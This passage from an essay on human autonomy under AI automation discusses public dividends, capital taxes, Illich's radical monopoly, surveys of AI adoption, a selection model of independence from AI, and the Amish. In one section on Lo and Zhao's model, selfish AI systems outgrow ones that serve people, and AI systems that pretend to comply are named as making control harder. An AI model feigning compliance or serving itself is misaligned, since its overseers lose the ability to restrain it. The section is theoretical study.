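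Drago and Laine don't trust institutions to last by themselves, and want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour essential forever is hopeless. They suggest that the ability to do serious damage also gives people power, and that a society might find a way to share enough of this power for everyone to have a say. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. It is an uncomfortable way to preserve democracy, since a frightened government might try to take that power away.

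### People with no assets, and public dividends

Many people have no capital to live on. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A house saves its owner rent, but it isn't used to make chips or robots, so automation would add little to its value.

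People without capital usually get it by saving from their wages, which they couldn't do if wages collapsed. The architect might retire on what she saved over thirty years, while her trainee, who has student debt, might never be able to save. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that society could end up with a permanent ruling caste even if the rich were generous enough to keep everyone comfortable.

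The obvious remedy is to give everyone a share of what the machines earn. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. American output is roughly $90,000 per person each year. If capital earned all of it and a public fund owned a tenth of the capital, the fund could pay each person $9,000 a year. If output grew tenfold, the fund could pay $90,000. But to keep its share of the economy, the fund would have to reinvest some of its returns. If it paid them all out while the economy grew 20% a year, its share would halve in less than four years.

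The government would need a way to pay for the fund. Trammell and Patel think democracies could tax capital more heavily after full automation, because they would no longer need to reward hard work. They favour a high, progressive tax on capital and call this essentially the only way to limit inequality. Albrecht (2026) disputes their case in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* and complains that it is easy to lose track of its separate questions, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

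Trammell and Patel admit that owners could avoid such a tax by building their next factories abroad. With returns of 5%, a low-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much of an investor's capital as a high-tax one. With returns of 100%, it would take a year at most. Owners can't move land, but if natural resources earn only 5% of income, a land tax could raise at most about $4,500 a person at today's American output.

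A dividend could also leave people dependent on whoever pays it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's money, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans could still earn money by working, and they could vote for someone else. People with no other income would be much more vulnerable, and Imas worries that a universal income would put them at the mercy of elected officials for their basic needs.

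He sees an advantage in "universal basic capital", which would give each person shares in their own name. A government would have to seize property to take the shares back, rather than just cut a payment. On Pettit's view, that would leave people freer, provided the courts still protected them. Someone would have to choose the shares, though, and today's leading AI company might fail. Trammell would rather use a broad tax to buy shares for everyone than take over a few famous companies.

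People could also sell their shares, spend the money and have nothing left for the rest of their lives. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how much people can spend. This would protect careless owners, but it would also give the government some of the control that private ownership was supposed to prevent.

None of these schemes would automatically help people in countries that own little of the world's AI. Poor countries have often caught up by combining foreign machinery with their own cheap labour, which wouldn't work if labour were no longer scarce. The token tax that *Position* proposes would help somewhat. A country would collect it when its residents used AI, for instance as 10% of the bill, even if the model ran on computers abroad. But the country could tax only the AI its residents could afford. For a larger income, residents would need shares in foreign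 companies, or foreign governments willing to pay people who can't vote for them.

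## Does competition leave room for people who hold back?

An income wouldn't be enough if the architect could no longer see a doctor, rent an office or file a planning application without using AI. This could happen without anyone forbidding her to hold back, if other people arranged their lives on the assumption that everyone uses AI.

### How an optional tool becomes compulsory

The social critic Ivan Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, called this a "radical monopoly". A radical monopoly exists when one type of product becomes the only way to meet a need and crowds out what people used to do for themselves. An ordinary monopoly limits only which brand people can buy, so if one company controlled the soft drink market, a thirsty person could still drink water.

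His best-known example is the car. No law makes people in Los Angeles drive, but cars need wide roads, which take up land and push places too far apart to walk between.

Suppose a woman walks a mile to the local shop, which takes her 20 minutes. Her neighbours buy cars, the shop closes, and a bigger one opens six miles away. The drivers get there in 12 minutes, 8 fewer than the old walk took, but she now has to walk for two hours each way. Illich writes more about roads, land and distance than about shops, but shopkeepers and employers also have reason to move once most people drive.

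An architect who holds back loses clients because her rivals are faster, but in a radical monopoly even someone with no rivals, like the woman, can lose a way of life that used to work.

Newer machines can also displace older and simpler ones. Illich describes the slow trucks that carried passengers and their goods together on dirt roads between Mexican villages in the 1930s, so that a farmer could ride to market with his pig. After 1945 the government spent more and more on highways between the main centres, and fast cars and specialised trucks replaced the old trucks everywhere but in the mountains and swamps. In most areas the farmer had to sell his pig to a meat merchant's driver or take a bus without it. Similarly, an architect who is happy with a drafting program without AI may find that its maker has stopped supporting it.

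Illich also warned that consumer protection can strengthen a radical monopoly. When campaigners win safer cars and better roads, people depend on cars more, and those who would rather walk are worse off. Aguirre's proposal to give AI assistants a legal duty to put their users first could have the same effect. If assistants became trustworthy, a planning office would have less reason to keep staff to help people who don't use them. That is no reason to prefer untrustworthy assistants, but the law may do nothing for people who don't want to use an assistant.

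He thought people usually discover a radical monopoly too late. Dutch cities are a partial exception. They made a lot of room for cars after the Second World War, but built cycle paths after protests in the 1970s over road deaths, and many people there now cycle to work. The cities could change course because voters still decided how the government spent its money.

AI may also be less likely to crowd out older methods than cars were. A highway and a footpath compete for the same land, but a planning office that uses AI could still accept plans drawn by hand, because the machine could read them. AI might even make it cheaper to serve people who prefer to write letters. But the office might raise its standards to match what AI can do. If it expected every applicant to test two hundred versions of a building for energy use, the architect could still submit her drawings, but she couldn't do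 the tests herself.

### How many firms use AI

So far, most American firms say they don't use AI. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses with employees whether they used it in any part of the business in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, puts the share that did at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 21.8% in late July 2026. That rise is slower than we would expect if firms had to adopt AI immediately or fail.

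However, the share of firms using AI has been rising faster. It grew by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April 2026 and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks, reaching 24.6% in early October. At the more recent rate, half of firms would be using AI by about March 2029.

Small firms were slower to adopt AI at first. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use didn't change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. By October, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, put the recent average rate of AI use at 23.3% for firms with one to four employees and 40.7% for those with at least 250.

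The wording of the question matters a lot. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. About 12% of the largest firms said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The new term covers the same ordinary products, including customer service chatbots. The share of firms answering yes stayed at about 24% to 25%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many of them.

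Other estimates are much higher. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms used AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) puts the share at 46.6%, based on business spending. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software, and its customers may be keener than most on new technology.

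Part of the difference comes from counting small and large firms equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but these firms employed 32% of workers. A job seeker's chance of encountering AI at work is therefore higher than the share of firms that use it.

But firms that use AI often don't use it for much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a gain unlikely to put a rival out of business.

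These figures suggest that people still have plenty of room to hold back, but they don't show that this will last. Walking was also easy while few people had cars. The test of a radical monopoly is what happens to the last tenth of people who go without the technology, which no survey from 2026 can measure.

People who don't use AI haven't necessarily refused it, either. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports a Census survey from June 2025 in which 40% of households with incomes below $25,000 had used AI in the past two months, compared with 77% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. Some of the poorer households may have had little use for AI or lacked a good computer. Their not using it isn't evidence that a person who needs AI for her work could choose to do without it.

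### What employers require and what holding back costs

An employee has less choice than the Census figures suggest if her boss insists on AI. Survey estimates of how common this is vary widely. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 2,078 American workers in which 6% said their employer required them to use AI and 2% said their employer prohibited it. CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* describes a poll of 1,295 business leaders in which 58% said their companies required it. Of those, one in ten said they had fired people who refused.

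A company counts towards the 58% even if it requires AI in only a few jobs. But 24% of the leaders said their companies required it in every role. Unless those companies are very small, we would expect far more than 6% of workers to face a requirement. The poll came from a company that sells AI tools for writing résumés, and neither survey is strong enough to settle the matter.

Most of the pressure to use AI probably falls short of an order. ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now is admit* reports a survey of 112,000 employees worldwide, in which 85% said their employer encouraged them to experiment with AI, though 42% weren't sure why they should use it. Korn Ferry's *Use AI on the Job—Or Else* describes companies that have begun to rate staff on their use of AI in performance reviews. An employee who gets a lower rating each year for holding back is still free to refuse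 in one sense, but she loses promotions and perhaps eventually her job.

Many employees seem able to do without AI for now. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, summarised in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), half used AI at work at least a few times a year and 13% used it daily. However, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup also found people who use AI are more likely to already have good jobs. If the better jobs come to require AI, people who hold back could still find work, but only in worse jobs.

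Small business owners can set their own rules, and their results show a possible disadvantage of doing so. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 26% of owners rarely or never used AI.

| How often the business used AI | Revenue grew in 2025 | Revenue fell in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently | 68% | 8.7% |
| Occasionally | 43% | 9.6% |
| Rarely or never | 37% | 21% |

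Businesses that rarely or never used AI were more than twice as likely to shrink. Avoiding AI may not have been the reason, because owners who are doing well have more money and energy to try new tools, and owners of failing businesses may have stopped trying anything. Most of the businesses that avoided AI still didn't shrink. Of all the owners, 23% said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, so holding back can be a selling point as long as enough customers want that.

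Survey data on large employers doesn't show that those without AI are falling behind either. In organisations with at least 10,000 employees that had not adopted AI, 36% of employees told Gallup that their organisation was expanding its workforce and 23% that it was cutting staff. In those that had adopted AI, the figures were 30% and 33%. The difference may only mean that firms with AI need fewer people, which would benefit the firms but hurt their staff.

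None of these surveys covers whether a customer who avoids AI can still get what she needs. A bank might report that it uses AI in customer service whether it has kept its telephone staff or replaced them all. The difference matters a lot to a holdout, because if she can reach her bank only by talking to a machine, her situation is much closer to Illich's Los Angeles. Lawmakers can prevent this by giving people a right to deal with a human official, but few people have that right yet.

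### A model of how much independence would survive

Surveys cover a few years at most, but *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore what competition would do over many generations. Lo and Zhao, from MIT's business school, treat people and AI systems as populations that affect each other's growth. In an appendix, they ask how many people natural selection would leave able to manage without AI.

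In the model, people who keep this ability stay independent of AI. In normal times they are less productive than people who rely on AI, so they have fewer children by a fraction *c*. But in each human generation there is a probability *p* that AI-dependent systems fail, and then only independent people have children. Each family line has an inherited tendency *f*, the share of its members who stay independent.

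If dependent people have one child each on the model's scale, a line grows by a factor of 1 − *cf* in a normal generation. When the systems fail, it grows by *f*(1 − *c*). Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the line that does best in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

*p* log[*f*(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

A slightly larger *f* adds *p*/*f* to this average through the bad generations and subtracts (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*) through the normal ones. The two effects balance when

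*f* = *p* ÷ *c*

If the failure probability *p* is larger than the cost *c*, the best share is 100%. With a cost of 0.3 and a failure probability of 0.03, the best share is 10%. The table shows the formula's results for other shares with the same cost and probability.

| Share who stay independent | Growth in a normal generation | Growth when AI systems fail | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
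| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The model is scaled so that dependent people have only one child each. All the lines therefore shrink, and only the comparison between them matters. A line with no independent members does best until the first failure, which wipes it out, while a line of only independent people is never harmed by a failure but has fewer children in every generation. So competition does leave some room for people who hold back, because they let a line survive a failure.

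Competition may leave too few people independent to keep the machines under control. In Lo and Zhao's example, serving people reduces an AI system's growth by a fifth. People can penalise systems that serve only themselves, for instance by refusing to deploy more copies. This penalty could halve such a system's growth if everyone were independent, but it shrinks in proportion as the share of independent people falls.

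Systems that serve people grow faster than selfish ones only if the penalty for selfishness is larger than a fifth, which requires more than 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, of people to be independent. If only 10% are, the penalty is 5%, so selfish systems grow at 95% of their full rate, while those that serve people grow at 80%. The calculation also assumes that people can always tell the two kinds of system apart. Control becomes harder if people make mistakes or if systems can pretend to comply.

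The gap between 10% and 40% exists because a family line keeps some independent members only to protect itself. Control over the machines benefits every line, including those that contribute nothing, so no line gains an advantage by contributing more. The two architects who both delegate are in a similar position. To close the gap without changing anyone's incentives to free-ride, the probability of failure would have to be above 12% per generation, or independence would have to reduce a person's number of children by less than 7.5%.

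More reliable AI widens the gap. If better engineering cut the chance of failure from 3% to 0.3%, the favoured share of independent people would fall from 10% to 1%. More productive AI would have a similar effect, because people who did without it would give up more. Better AI would therefore leave fewer people able to restrain AI that goes wrong. Rapid turnover has the opposite effect, because many generations of AI within one human lifetime create more chances for failure. Lo and Zhao calculate that if each AI generation had a 1% chance of failure, 13 AI generations per human generation would be enough to keep independence above 40%. With a 0.2% chance, it would take 64.

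Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and that the quantities behind them are hard to estimate. Nobody knows how often AI-dependent systems will fail or how much people will give up by staying independent. The model also assumes an extremely harsh failure, in which everyone who depends on AI is left without children, though in a real breakdown independent people would probably feed some of their neighbours.

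The biggest difficulty is that independence isn't inherited like eye colour, since people can learn to do without a machine, or forget how, within a few years. Selection among family lines is also very slow. Under the formula, a line with 40% independent members would shrink by about 5% per generation relative to one with 10%, so its relative size would take 13 generations, or more than three centuries, to halve. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether the architect will be able to hold back in 2040.

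Its reasoning may apply better to firms, which copy one another and go bankrupt much faster than families die out. A firm that pays to keep its staff able to work without AI bears that cost every year but benefits only during an outage, and it could lose its customers long before then. An outage is also unlikely to destroy every unprepared firm, which leaves even less reason to prepare. Governments could change this by requiring hospitals or power companies to keep people who can run them without AI, as they already require banks to hold reserves.

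### What the Amish have managed

Some people accept the disadvantages of doing without a technology for reasons other than insurance. The Amish, a Christian group with roots in sixteenth-century Switzerland, are the best-known holdouts in a rich country. They live mainly in the United States, in communities that limit cars, mains electricity, telephones and computers.

The Amish accept some technologies and restrict others, mostly according to what each would do to the community. Each church district, usually 20 to 40 families, has its own unwritten rules, called the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. Many districts let people ride in cars but not own them, because a car would make it easy to live far from one's neighbours. They may allow a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane, where it can't interrupt dinner. Many workshops run their tools on compressed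 air from a diesel engine, which avoids connecting the home to the electricity grid. Some districts watch how a few members fare with a device before deciding whether to allow it.

The Amish come close to what Heidegger hoped for, since they use devices and can also let them go. But Heidegger imagined this as one person's attitude, whereas among the Amish the community decides. An Amish carpenter without a car isn't at a disadvantage to his neighbour, who doesn't have one either. In effect, the district has changed the scores in the architects' dilemma for its members.

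The Amish population in North America has also grown quickly, from about 178,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 by 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years. Few outsiders join, so the growth comes from large families, often with six or more children, and from the roughly 85% of children who choose baptism as young adults and stay.

In Lo and Zhao's terms, this looks like independence with a negative cost, because people who hold back have more children than people who don't. The Amish do have less schooling and fewer careers open to them. But they show that a group can fall behind economically without dying out, provided it raises children who want to stay. The model's assumption that behaviour is inherited fits some communities, such as the Amish, much better than it fits a lone architect, who has nobody to share her rules with.

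It is less clear that the Amish way of life protects individual autonomy. A baptised adult who breaks the rules and won't repent may be shunned, with friends and even family keeping their distance. Someone who never joins the church can leave without being shunned, but she will have finished school at about 14. An Amish person is independent of machines but relies heavily on her neighbours' approval, and someone who wants to run her own life might not think that a good exchange.

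### What the Amish need from everyone else

Amish independence relies on non-Amish society. In many settlements land is expensive and most men no longer farm. They build furniture and sheds for outside customers, or work in factories. In northern Indiana many of them make recreational vehicles, and when that industry collapsed in the 2008 recession, Amish workers lost their jobs too. The Amish go to modern hospitals, and as workplaces and shops have moved further away, many pay neighbours to drive them, so even they haven't fully escaped the radical monopoly of the car.

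The Amish also need legal exemptions. Wisconsin once fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children out of school after eighth grade, when the state required attendance until 16. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that punishing them violated their freedom of religion. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security taxes in 1965. The Supreme Court denied an Amish employer a similar exemption for his workers in 1982, and Congress didn't grant one until 1988. A 2004 law lets Amish teenagers work in woodworking shops that are closed to others their age.

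The architect couldn't rely on these exemptions. In *Yoder* the court stressed that the Amish had three centuries of history and a shared religion. It said that someone who rejected modern values for personal or philosophical reasons, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not have the same claim. A person who avoids AI because she values her own judgment has reasons much closer to Thoreau's, so she would need a new law or many people who agreed with her.

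Parts of the Amish example would still be useful in a world run by machines, because they don't depend on having human neighbours. A community could still decide together which tools to accept, judge them by their effects on its members, and teach its children how to live without the rest. A group that grew its own food and trained its own doctors would also need less from outside.

Amish furniture sells because people with money like it, and the Amish buy land with the proceeds. If machines made better furniture for almost nothing, the community would struggle to earn an income, and machine-run companies might outbid it for land. The Amish are pacifists who rely on other people's police and courts to protect what they own. Their legal exemptions came from judges and legislators who could understand what a family or a faith means to someone. They are also few and peaceful, so tolerating them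 has never been much of a burden.

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, may be a closer comparison for life beside a superintelligence. They reject nearly all contact, need no customers or schools, and have kept their own way of life next to a country with more than a billion people and nuclear weapons. But they couldn't keep out a determined government. They remain undisturbed because India forbids anyone to approach the island and enforces the ban. The islanders had no part in making that law, and they would probably have no way to object if India repealed it.
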